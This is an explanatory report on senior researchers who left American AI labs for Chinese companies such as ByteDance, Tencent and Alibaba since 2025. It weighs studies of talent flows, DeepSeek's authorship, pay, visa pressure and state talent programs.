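# Senior researchers moving from American AI labs to Chinese labs

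## Who has moved, and into what posts?

Since early 2025, several researchers who helped build the leading American AI models have taken posts at Chinese companies. They are usually called returnees, meaning people born or first educated in China who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in China or with a Chinese company. They are few, and are of interest mostly because they entered at such senior levels. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to run foundational research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the owner of WeChat, while in his twenties.

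Both companies train their own foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can each be adapted to many products, such as a chatbot, a coding tool and a search box. ByteDance does this in a division called Seed, which it set up in early 2023 after ChatGPT's success. Tencent calls both its models and the team that builds them Hunyuan, and Alibaba uses Qwen in the same way. Baidu has Ernie, and the phone maker Xiaomi has MiMo. Among the younger companies, CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) highlighted DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI.

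A Chinese recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) said that only about a dozen companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text or other data. It requires tens of thousands of chips, steady electricity, data engineering and years of funding, according to Huxiu's *AI人才回流大厂* (2026), an essay on young scientists joining big companies. Post-training follows, and includes the reinforcement learning that turns the raw model into a useful assistant or agent.

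A research head decides how to spend all this. They choose the next model's design and training data, and which experiments get chips first. If they choose wrongly before a big pre-training run, the company may find out only after the run has used weeks of computing. According to the Huxiu essay, the big companies have given their young recruits real power over technical direction, resources, hiring and products, as well as a salary and a title. That is the essayist's judgement, and the reporting lines below are better evidence for it than the recruits' titles.

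In this report, a "senior move" is a move by someone who led research, or was a recognised main contributor, at the lab they left, whatever their new post. This excludes the many engineers who change employers without having led anything, as well as people who rose to the top inside China. The second exclusion matters because Chinese companies also give senior posts to people who have not worked at an American lab. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's MiMo, took a master's degree at Peking University and co-wrote the DeepSeek-V2 paper. Sun Tianxiang, who heads foundation-model research at Baidu, has a doctorate from Fudan University in Shanghai and led the work on MOSS, one of the first ChatGPT-like models open to the Chinese public.

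In an earlier wave, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, became chief scientist of Baidu in 2014 and resigned in March 2017. Two months later Tencent announced that Yu Dong, a principal researcher in Microsoft's speech and dialog group, would be deputy head of its AI Lab, according to Fortune's *Chinese Social Media Giant Tencent Steps Up Its A.I. Push* (2017). The lab was a year old and had more than 50 researchers and 200 engineers in Shenzhen. Tencent hired Yu to lead work on speech recognition and language understanding and to open a branch in Seattle, with a planned staff of about 20, so he did not move to Shenzhen. Ng and Yu joined research labs at companies whose main business was something else, whereas the people who have moved since 2025 work on models that their employers are putting straight into their main products.

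### The moves since 2025

| Person | Old post | New post | Date | Did the company confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Vice president, Google DeepMind | Head of foundational research, ByteDance Seed | February 2025 | First reports rest on ByteDance employees |
| Yao Shunyu | Researcher, OpenAI | Chief AI scientist, Tencent | Left OpenAI September 2025; appointed 17 December 2025 | Yes, in December 2025 |
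| Tian Yonglong | Researcher, OpenAI | Head of multimodal models, Tencent Hunyuan | Joined July 2026; named head by September 2026 | Reports rest on a source at Tencent and on Chinese media |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba | Since early 2025 | No statement cited |
| Luo Jianlan | Google DeepMind | AgiBot, a robotics firm | Since early 2025 | No statement cited |
| Roger Jiang | OpenAI | His own robotics start-up, Shenzhen | Since early 2025 | Founder, so no employer to confirm it |
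| Wang Ruochen | Researcher, OpenAI | Not known | Departure reported 25 November 2026 | No employer named |

Everyone in the table came from Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers may also have left Meta, Apple, Nvidia or xAI for Chinese labs without being reported. Journalists write about a departure when readers will recognize the name, and the names readers recognize are from DeepMind and OpenAI.

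### Wu Yonghui

Wu is the clearest case of a senior move. He took his first degree at Nanjing University and a master's and doctorate at the University of California, Riverside, finishing in 2008 and joining Google the same year. Tech Buzz China's researcher profile *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026) lists him at Google Brain from 2014 to 2023 and credits him with leading Google Neural Machine Translation, which moved Google's translation service onto neural networks. In 2023 he became a Google Fellow, one of the company's highest ranks for engineers, and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind.

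His role in Gemini, Google's family of foundation models, is less clear. The Information called him one of the key researchers in charge of it, while Tech Buzz China says only that he was involved. Either description would make this a senior move.

Wu joined ByteDance in February 2025 after 17 years at Google. ByteDance was under pressure from DeepSeek, whose chatbot had passed ByteDance's own, Doubao, in daily users in late January, according to figures in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. Wu reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, rather than to Zhu Wenjia, the existing head of Seed. This put him on a level with the company's top executives, including Shou Zi Chew, who runs TikTok.

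Several team leaders who had reported to Zhu now reported to Wu, including Li Hang, the director of ByteDance's AI Lab, and Xiang Liang, who had led the development of Doubao's language model. Zhu kept responsibility for applications, while Wu took over infrastructure and algorithm design for large models. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, compared Wu's job to that of a chief scientist.

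ByteDance did not announce any of this. The South China Morning Post relied on ByteDance employees who could see the internal reporting system, The Information on two employees, and Jiemian on its own sources. The three accounts agree on the employer, the kind of work and the reporting line to Liang, and employees are unlikely to misremember a reporting line they saw in an internal directory. The hire is therefore about as certain as unannounced news gets. The exact split of duties between Wu and Zhu is less certain because the Chinese press got it from people close to the company.

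### Yao Shunyu

Yao's record is of a different sort. He never ran a large group at an American lab. He made his name with papers, most of them written as a student. (A second researcher named Yao Shunyu worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the one at Tencent also goes by Vinces Yao.)

Most details of Yao's early career come from a summary attached to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Caixin labels the summary as AI-generated, and it gets some dates wrong, including the year of his appointment, so its outline is more reliable than its specifics. Yao comes from Hefei, won medals in programming olympiads and studied in the "Yao Class", an elite computer-science programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He worked on computer vision during an exchange at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, then began a doctorate at Princeton in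 2019 and switched to language. He chose to work with OpenAI's GPT-2, which writes text from left to right, at a time when most researchers favoured BERT, a model good at filling in missing words.

Yao became known for *ReAct*, a 2022 paper. He and his co-authors had a language model alternate between writing out a step of reasoning and taking an action, such as looking something up, and gave it the result of each action before its next step. This worked better on several tasks than reasoning or acting alone, because the model could use its reasoning to choose the next action and the results to correct its reasoning. Many of today's AI agents run on a loop of this kind.

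*Tree of Thoughts*, published in 2023, let a model try several lines of reasoning, judge which looked promising and abandon the bad ones. Yao also worked on SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether a model can fix real software bugs.

People already use WeChat to message, pay and shop, so Tencent would have many uses for a model that can act as well as talk. When news of his hiring first came out, he was expected to work on building AI into Tencent's existing services.

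Between Princeton and Tencent, Yao worked at Sierra, an American start-up that makes customer-service agents, and then at OpenAI, which he joined in 2024. Sources differ on how senior he was there. Zheng (2026), in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*, wrote that he led the development of OpenAI's agents. According to the Caixin summary, he helped launch them, including Operator, which uses a web browser for the user, and Deep Research, which gathers sources and writes reports. The weaker claim seems safer because he had been at OpenAI for little more than a year. Under either account, Yao counts as a senior researcher because of his papers.

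Yao left OpenAI in September 2025. Bloomberg was the first to report it, citing people familiar with the matter. Neither OpenAI nor Yao commented, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*. Tencent's only public response was to dismiss as rumour a figure for his pay circulating in the Chinese press. The company did not say what his role was until three months later.

On 17 December 2025 Tencent announced that Yao would be chief AI scientist in the chief executive's office, reporting to Martin Lau, the company's president. Tencent also put him in charge of two new departments, one for AI infrastructure and one for large language models, for which he reports to Lu Shan, the head of its engineering group. Yao moved directly from a research job to these posts, whereas Wu had already been a vice president before he took a comparable job.

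### Tian Yonglong and the others

Tian Yonglong followed Yao from OpenAI to Tencent in July 2026. Like Yao, he went to Tsinghua. He then took a master's degree at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a doctorate at MIT under the computer-vision researcher Phillip Isola. The Standard, citing mainland media, reports that he worked on models that interpret images at Google Research and then Google DeepMind until May 2024. It says he joined OpenAI that October and was heavily involved in the company's main image and video technology. A source at Tencent told Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, that he would work on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together.

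Two months later, TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet Guandian, reported that Tian had a bigger job. He now led Hunyuan's multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text, and answered directly to Yao. Tencent has a second multimodal team, in its AGI Research Center, and ChinaTechNews names its head as Feng Jiashi, who came from ByteDance. Tian is a borderline case of a senior move, because the reports describe him as an important contributor at OpenAI but don't say that he led anything there.

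Zhou Hao went from Google DeepMind to Alibaba, the third big internet company to hire from one of the two American labs. Luo Jianlan left DeepMind for AgiBot, a robotics firm, and Roger Jiang left OpenAI to start a robotics company in Shenzhen. These two moves are included because both men came from American labs, but they are weaker evidence about the race in language models. Jiang's move is also weaker evidence about recruitment, because he founded a company instead of joining one.

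The newest case is Wang Ruochen. The outlet DeepTech reported on 25 November 2026 that he had left OpenAI and returned to China. Yang (2026), in *消息称OpenAI研究员王若宸已离职回国* (roughly, "OpenAI researcher Wang Ruochen said to have left and returned to China"), repeated the report and added a career history. Wang joined OpenAI in February 2025, straight from a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles. Within five months he had led the work on a voice model for ChatGPT that OpenAI demonstrated at the launch of GPT-5. If that account is right, he was a main contributor, and his would count as a senior move once he takes a new post. His next post was unconfirmed in late November. He may join a Chinese lab or start a company, and either would fit the pattern of the other cases.

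### Where "moving to China" misleads

Wu may have joined ByteDance without moving to China, though headlines tend to treat the two as one event. Tech Buzz China's profile of him lists San Jose, California, after his ByteDance post at the end of his career entry. The listing is only a place name in a profile that the publisher has marked as needing more research, so it does not settle where he lives. But it is plausible that he lives there, because the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan were all expanding their California offices to hire from American rivals, and a research head with a team there would have reason to stay.

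Microsoft has had a research lab in Beijing since 1998, and many of its researchers were in China all along. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president who had worked for the company in China, founded the Shanghai model developer StepFun in 2023, before the current wave. The group behind WizardLM, a series of openly released language models, left Microsoft for Tencent in 2025. In both cases an American company lost experienced people, but these moves provide very little evidence of whether researchers are leaving the United States.

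## How large is the flow, and how much do Chinese labs depend on it?

Nobody has a full count of the researchers who leave American AI labs for Chinese ones. Several partial counts, each covering a different group of people, together suggest that the flow has grown recently. They also suggest that it is still small compared with the number of Chinese researchers who stay in the United States, and even smaller compared with the number of Chinese graduates who never leave China.

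### Counting the people who left

The most direct count comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They started from an existing sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose authors often serve as a sample of top AI researchers. Of the 675, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

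That means fewer than two in a hundred left for China per year. Because the sample is small, the true six-year rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent, but even 18 percent would leave a large majority in the United States. Similarly, MacroPolo (2020), the think-tank project that built the original sample, found that 88 percent of the Chinese researchers who finished graduate school in the United States had stayed to work there, and only 10 percent had gone back.

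The sample is less informative about senior staff at the leading labs. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are professors and six are still finishing doctorates or postdoctoral research. The other 41 work at companies, more than half of them at seven large technology firms that include Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the six years also came before the moves described above. Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu left their American employers only in the final year.

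Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at top universities, two took leadership roles at big technology companies that focus on AI, and two founded start-ups.

One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, took his first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. He then started Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars. It releases its Kimi models openly, and many American start-ups now build on them. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026).

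Sheehan and Zhuang date Yang's return to China to 2023, when he founded the company, while The Straits Times reports that he returned after finishing his doctorate in 2019. Either way, he returned well before the current wave. He had also been only an intern at Google and Meta, so a count of senior departures from American labs would leave him out, even though he founded one of China's strongest model developers.

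The only figure for the past two years comes from recruiters. Three headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped more than 30 US-based researchers make such a move in 12 months, against a low single-digit number the year before. Part of that rise could reflect new business for these three firms rather than more moves. Headhunters know only their own placements, so they miss anyone a company approached directly, and they have some interest in describing a busy market. Still, 30 is a rough minimum, and it doesn't conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because a jump in the final year would barely show in a six-year count of 100 people.

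Younger researchers may be going back at a higher rate. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 70 percent of the AI researchers in their circle stay in the United States and 30 percent return, though this is only one person's impression. Among Chinese doctorate holders across all of science and engineering, the share still in the United States five years later has fallen from more than 90 percent to about 83 percent, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. If AI resembles the other sciences, 30 percent is too high, but the return rate is probably rising.

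### Why China's share has risen so fast

A much larger study, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* for the Carnegie Endowment, found that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27 percent to 41 percent in the three years to 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 percent to 34 percent. These figures do not by themselves show that researchers were leaving America in large numbers.

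Ma and Yang used NeurIPS authors too. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and they traced about 40 percent of those authors from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the career histories came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

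The study counts a researcher's origin as the country of the first degree. Multiplying the share of researchers who come from China by the share of those who work there shows where China's gain came from:

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Of these, now work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Both (the first row times the second) | 26% | 39% |
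| All who work in China, whatever their origin | 27% | 41% |

Almost everyone in the bottom row is also in the row above it, so China's workforce at this level is nearly all Chinese-trained. If the second row had stayed at 57 percent, the third would have reached only about 32 percent in 2025. So roughly half of the rise comes from China training a larger part of the field, which doesn't involve anyone leaving America. The other half comes from more of those graduates working in China.

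Returnees are part of that second half, but they can't be much of it unless the flow is far larger than any other source suggests. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares, which show that China gained 13.5 percentage points. That is equivalent to nearly 1,400 of the 10,280 people in Ma and Yang's sample. The headhunters' 30 placements would have added 0.3 percentage points if all of them had been in the sample.

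The table alone cannot settle this, because it counts both researchers who returned with an American doctorate and those who never left as working in China. Ma and Yang attribute the change mainly to people staying in China, as jobs there became easier to find and American visas harder to get. A computer-science professor at a leading American public university says in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. This is only anecdotal support, but these two universities now rank first and second among all institutions in Ma and Yang's data, and a generation ago their best graduates would have been likely candidates for an American doctorate.

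The study has weaknesses. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, while the 2025 one depends on researchers whose histories could be traced, and Chinese and American authors may not fill in their profiles equally well. The Economist separately analyzed the same conference and found that 51 percent of authors had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma. The six-point gap between 51 and 57 percent suggests how much the method matters. It is too small to undo China's gain, though it could narrow the lead over the United States. A bigger problem for this report is that many NeurIPS authors are academics rather than AI lab staff, and someone working full-time on an unreleased model may publish nothing.

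Ma and Yang also report a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a "net loss" of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to be the number of people who work in a country now minus the number who took their first degree there. China trains 57 percent of the sample and employs 41 percent, so it has a net loss even though it has just taken the lead. The totals accumulate over whole careers, so they are weak evidence of who moved in 2025.

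### The 30-to-1 ratio

Another number from the same study has caused more confusion. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one in China had made "the opposite journey". The Straits Times reprinted the article, including that phrase, as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Indian news agency IANS went further in *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), reporting that one researcher moves from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, which makes the ratio look like a measure of returnees.

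The Carnegie Endowment study compares the number of researchers of Chinese origin in the United States with the number of American origin in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022 and 30 to 1 in 2025, but it doesn't measure how many researchers move from American labs to Chinese ones. Origin means the country of the first degree, so Yao Shunyu would have counted as a researcher of Chinese origin in the United States while he worked at OpenAI, and would not count on either side since joining Tencent in China. A Chinese citizen who went to an American college at 18 and later moved home would count as an American in China.

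The ratio is therefore useful for assessing China's difficulty in attracting foreigners, the subject of the New York Times report. The closest equivalent for the return of Chinese researchers is Sheehan and Zhuang's count, in which ten went to China and 87 stayed.

### Who built DeepSeek?

A small flow could still matter a great deal if Chinese labs relied on it for their key people. The best evidence concerns DeepSeek. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked up everyone named on its main research papers. According to Stanford HAI, they took each person's publications and past affiliations from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and used software to reconstruct where each had worked.

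Johnston and Zegart's first study covered 223 authors across five papers. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covers 356 authors across seven papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model from April 2026. They found affiliations for 271 of them. Of these 271, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation at some point.

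The homegrown share would be 41 percent if none of the 85 missing authors had spent their careers in China, and 65 percent if all of them had. OpenAlex can also mix up people who share a name, which is a risk in a field with two prominent researchers named Yao Shunyu. But even at the low end of that range, a large part of DeepSeek's research staff has no foreign experience on record.

The company's core group looks more international than the rest. Of the 31 people who signed all seven papers, only ten had worked solely in China. The 80 authors with American ties are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The median for all authors is 681, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a few famous papers can raise an average considerably.

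However, an American affiliation can reflect only a short stay. In their first study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 63 percent of the DeepSeek authors with American ties had spent just one year in the country. A student who visited for two semesters counts the same as someone who ran a team at Google. In the update, only 13 people had spent five years or more in the United States.

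Johnston and Zegart's data can't support their conclusion that America has a retention problem. They base it on the finding that 70.3 percent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. But everyone in the sample had co-authored a DeepSeek paper, so nearly everyone had some reason to be in China, and the sample could not include the thousands of Chinese researchers who stayed at American universities and companies. Their other conclusion, that China now produces strong AI researchers who have never passed through the United States, is much better supported, because it requires only that such people work at a leading lab.

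DeepSeek is also only one company. ByteDance put a Google vice president in charge of research, and Moonshot has a founder trained at Carnegie Mellon, so an outsider's experience may matter more at those companies.

Some evidence from other sciences suggests that a few returnees can have a large effect on the people around them. Shihang Ru and colleagues studied more than 600,000 papers in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, in a working paper summarised by Stanford SCCEI. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the total came from the United States. When local scientists first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of the quality of their work rose by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent after three years. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics,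 and were weak or absent in the life sciences. These results make a large effect at Chinese AI labs plausible, but they can't be used to estimate its size, because an AI company with thousands of chips and a product to ship differs from a chemistry department.

### Traffic the other way

Some of the people ByteDance hired from Google have returned to American employers. Qiao Siyuan, a Johns Hopkins PhD who had worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, followed Wu to ByteDance in early 2025. By November he had left for Meta, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu led VideoPoet, a Google video generation project, before ByteDance hired him in February 2024 to run its research in the same area. He left for Apple in 2025. Jiang's move to ByteDance would count as a senior one, and it came a year before Wu's.

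Tian Zhi, a technical lead who had mentored recruits in ByteDance's programme for top young researchers, also left in 2025. Meta has also hired from Alibaba.

These cases are too few to estimate how often researchers return. But a study that checks where people were in 2019 and again in 2025 would record Jiang as someone who never left. Such studies therefore somewhat undercount the researchers who have tried a Chinese lab. Lists of hires include people who later left, so they overstate how many have stayed.

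American labs still have many more researchers who could move to Chinese labs. The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and 凤凰网 reported that half of the original staff of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according to a leaked list. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Many of these researchers chose an American university years ago, so the effects of recent changes in visas and research funding may not show up in these figures for some time.

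## Why did they go, and who recruited them?

Of the senior researchers who have joined Chinese labs since 2025, only Yao Shunyu at Tencent seems to have publicly explained why. The main news reports on Wu Yonghui, Zhou Hao and Tian Yonglong don't quote them on their reasons. The other evidence comes from recruiters and former colleagues, and from commentators who are mostly talking about Chinese scientists in general.

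### What the researchers have said

Yao made his first public appearance as a Tencent employee on 10 January 2026. He said he had been busy building models and products and that it felt great to be back in China (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*).

He gave fuller reasons in June, on stage at a Tencent conference with Tang Daosheng, who runs the company's cloud business. 黄, in *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (roughly, "Yao Shunyu's first appearance at a Tencent conference"), reports two. The first was that Tencent has many good problems and many products. Yao said AI researchers used to look for a special method for each problem, but pre-training and post-training now work on almost anything, so the hard part is choosing what to use them on. The second was the culture. Tencent's top executives had been frank with him about the company's weaknesses from their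 first conversation, and he thought the company relied more on trust than on metrics.

Yao was unlikely to say he came for the money while sharing a stage with one of Tencent's top executives. But he held his view about problems before he had any reason to flatter the company. Caijing's report on the same event traces it to a blog post he published in 2025, while still at OpenAI. His praise for Tencent's culture is weaker evidence, because most new executives would say something similar.

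Yao may have gone to China partly because the organisation he wanted did not exist there yet. In June he said he wanted to build a long-term one devoted to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He doesn't seem to have left because he thought Chinese labs had caught up. In January he had said that OpenAI was still the most likely place for the next fundamental advance, and that a Chinese company might join the top tier in three to five years. He also listed what Chinese labs lacked, including chips and a culture that rewards risky research.

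Of these researchers, the other Yao Shunyu has written most openly about politics. He is a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on its Claude models, and resigned in September 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", in particular a recent announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He added that most people at Anthropic would probably disagree with that description. He attributed the other 60 percent to internal matters he could not discuss.

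He joined Google DeepMind ten days after resigning. His case shows that hostility towards China can lead a good researcher to leave an American lab, but it's a poor example of hostility sending people to China, because he was free to choose any employer and chose another American one.

Apple wanted to hire Yang Zhilin, but he founded Moonshot AI instead. His doctoral supervisor at Carnegie Mellon, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled him saying that he would regret it all his life if he didn't try to start a company, according to The Straits Times. This explains why he turned down a job, but not why he started the company in Beijing rather than California.

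### Authority over a model program

The jobs are the best evidence that authority mattered. Wu was to report directly to ByteDance's chief executive, and Yao was given two departments to run. Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* says ByteDance confirmed to a reporter that Wu would handle basic research and Zhu Wenjia applications, but insiders cited in the same article said Wu was replacing Zhu as head of Seed.

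Alibaba hired Zhou to lead post-training research for Qwen, replacing Yu Bowen, according to sources cited in KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen*. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, had just left, and Alibaba had committed 380 billion yuan over three years to AI and cloud computing.

Yao gained more than Wu, and it's hard to imagine OpenAI offering him a comparable job at 27 or 28. But a job offer shows what the company thought would persuade the candidate, which may not be what did. Bigger jobs also tend to come with more money, so these cases can't separate the appeal of the job from the appeal of the pay.

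Some younger researchers also cite the work itself as a reason to consider Chinese labs. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, where ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou had recruiting booths, a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told Nikkei that frontier work was now possible in China as well. The student had also heard that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, which made a Chinese employer more appealing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Nikkei that five or ten years earlier, researchers had to go to the United States to do the best AI work.

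Recruiters noticed more interest from graduates of American universities after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Victor Huang, a co-founder of the start-up Manycore, told Fortune (2025) that the company was flooded with applications from graduates of Harvard, Stanford and other top American schools, when it had once struggled to hire engineers even from Chinese universities. He had good reason to publicize this, and applications don't show how many people moved, but his account fits what the students say.

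### Pay

Sources disagree about pay. The headhunters in the Financial Times's April 2026 report say top Chinese offers now beat Silicon Valley's after tax and living costs. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, says Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large as those at China's big technology companies. Her estimate appears in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026).

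Both could be right, because the headhunters are describing the best offers and Lee is describing the general gap. But tax and living costs would have to close a large gap. A researcher who can earn $3 million a year in California or $1 million in China would keep about $1.5 million in California, where tax takes roughly half. In China, where the top rate is 45 percent, the researcher would keep a little under $600,000. Shenzhen and its neighbouring cities refund income tax above 15 percent to some people recruited from abroad, and a researcher who qualified would keep about $850,000. That is still well short of $1.5 million, and lower living costs are unlikely to make up the difference at this level of income. If the American offer were only twice as large as the Chinese one, at $2 million, the researcher would keep about $1 million in California, and the Shenzhen offer would nearly match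 it after the refund.

So the headhunters' claim is plausible for a few people with exceptional offers or favourable tax treatment, but unlikely to hold for most. Headhunters also benefit when candidates believe it.

Chinese media speculated that Tencent had offered Yao a package of more than 100 million yuan, about $14 million, which is the best-known figure for an individual. Tencent denied it, The Decoder reported, but gave no other figure, so his pay may have been somewhat lower, much lower or structured differently. Even $14 million would not have been the top of the market in 2025, when Meta was reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. No comparable figure has come out for Wu, Zhou or Tian, so pay remains a likely motive that nobody outside the companies can measure.

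### Family, visas and suspicion

Kwan's paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*, lists family ties, a sense of belonging and better schooling for children as reasons Chinese researchers return home. The spread of international schools in China, for example, makes it easier for families to return with children who grew up speaking English. These reasons are plausible in general, but the only evidence for them among the senior movers is Yao's remark about being back. They may not apply to Wu at all, since his Tech Buzz China profile suggests he still lives in San Jose.

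There is much more evidence that the United States has become less welcoming. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 until the Biden administration ended it, was meant to catch economic spies but in practice focused on scientists who had not disclosed foreign funding or affiliations. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese descent. Kwan reports that in a survey of Chinese scientists and engineers in the United States that ended in March 2022, 61 percent had thought about leaving and 72 percent did not feel safe doing research there. Since then, the second Trump administration has cut research funding, revoked some Chinese students' visas and put a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

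However, researchers who think about leaving may not do so. Most of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment count stayed in the United States through many of these changes. The pressure also falls mainly on academics, who depend on federal grants and have to disclose their foreign ties to get them, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their researchers out of company funds.

The H-1B fee came too late to explain the two best-known moves. The administration announced it in September 2025, the month Yao left OpenAI and seven months after Wu joined ByteDance. The fee also applies to new applications, so it would matter more to a student looking for a first job than to a researcher already working in California. Students sound worried. One at the University of Texas told Nikkei that people with O-1 visas, for those of extraordinary ability, were probably safe, but was unsure what Trump would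 do.

Immigration pressure is therefore a good explanation for why fewer Chinese students are arriving and perhaps for why more new graduates are going home. The claim that it explains the senior researchers' moves is mostly inference by commentators.

### Did talent programs recruit them?

China's central government began its best-known talent program, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008. Cities and provinces followed with their own, including the Pujiang program in Shanghai and the Peacock Plan in Shenzhen. Beijing stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan after American investigators began looking into its members, and Reuters reported in 2023 that a program called Qiming had replaced it. ByteDance and Tencent also run their own talent programs.

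| Program | Who qualifies | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents Plan (national, from 2008) | Established scientists and entrepreneurs working abroad, with a branch for younger researchers | Typically a bonus of 1 million yuan in the 2010s, plus research funds |
| Qiming (national) | Experts trained abroad in sensitive fields such as chips, usually with a doctorate | Signing bonus of 3 million to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home, as of 2023 |
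| Peacock Plan (Shenzhen) | People with strong records whom Shenzhen employers hire from abroad | 1.6 million to 3 million yuan in the 2010s |
| K visa (national, from October 2025) | Young foreign graduates and researchers in science and technology | Long stays and repeated entry without a sponsor, but no money |
| Top Seed (ByteDance) | Recent PhD graduates and current students | A full-time job or a research internship |
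| Qingyun (Tencent) | Students and new graduates in technical fields | A job or an internship |

Most of these are a poor fit for someone like Wu or Yao. Qingyun and ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program* are for people at the start of their careers. The K visa helps only foreigners, including people born in China who have taken another nationality. Qiming is the most plausible route, but its bonus of up to about $700,000 is less than a leading AI researcher can earn in a year at an American lab.

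No public evidence ties any of the named senior moves to a state program. From what is known, Yao's recruitment looks like ordinary executive hiring. He talked to several of Tencent's top managers and then joined. Reports on Wu and Zhou likewise describe companies filling posts. Qiming doesn't publish the names of its members, and a company could help a new recruit claim a local subsidy, so state money may have played some part without anyone reporting it. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had strong commercial reasons to hire these people and could easily afford to.

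### Legal limits on moving

American law does little to stop a researcher from joining a Chinese AI company. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make certain advanced chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said that helping to train an AI model for a Chinese company can also require one, if the person knows the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Neither measure prevented an American from working on a consumer chatbot at ByteDance or Tencent. The Pentagon listed Tencent as a Chinese military company in January 2025, but the listing restricts the Pentagon's contracts and does not bar anyone from working there.

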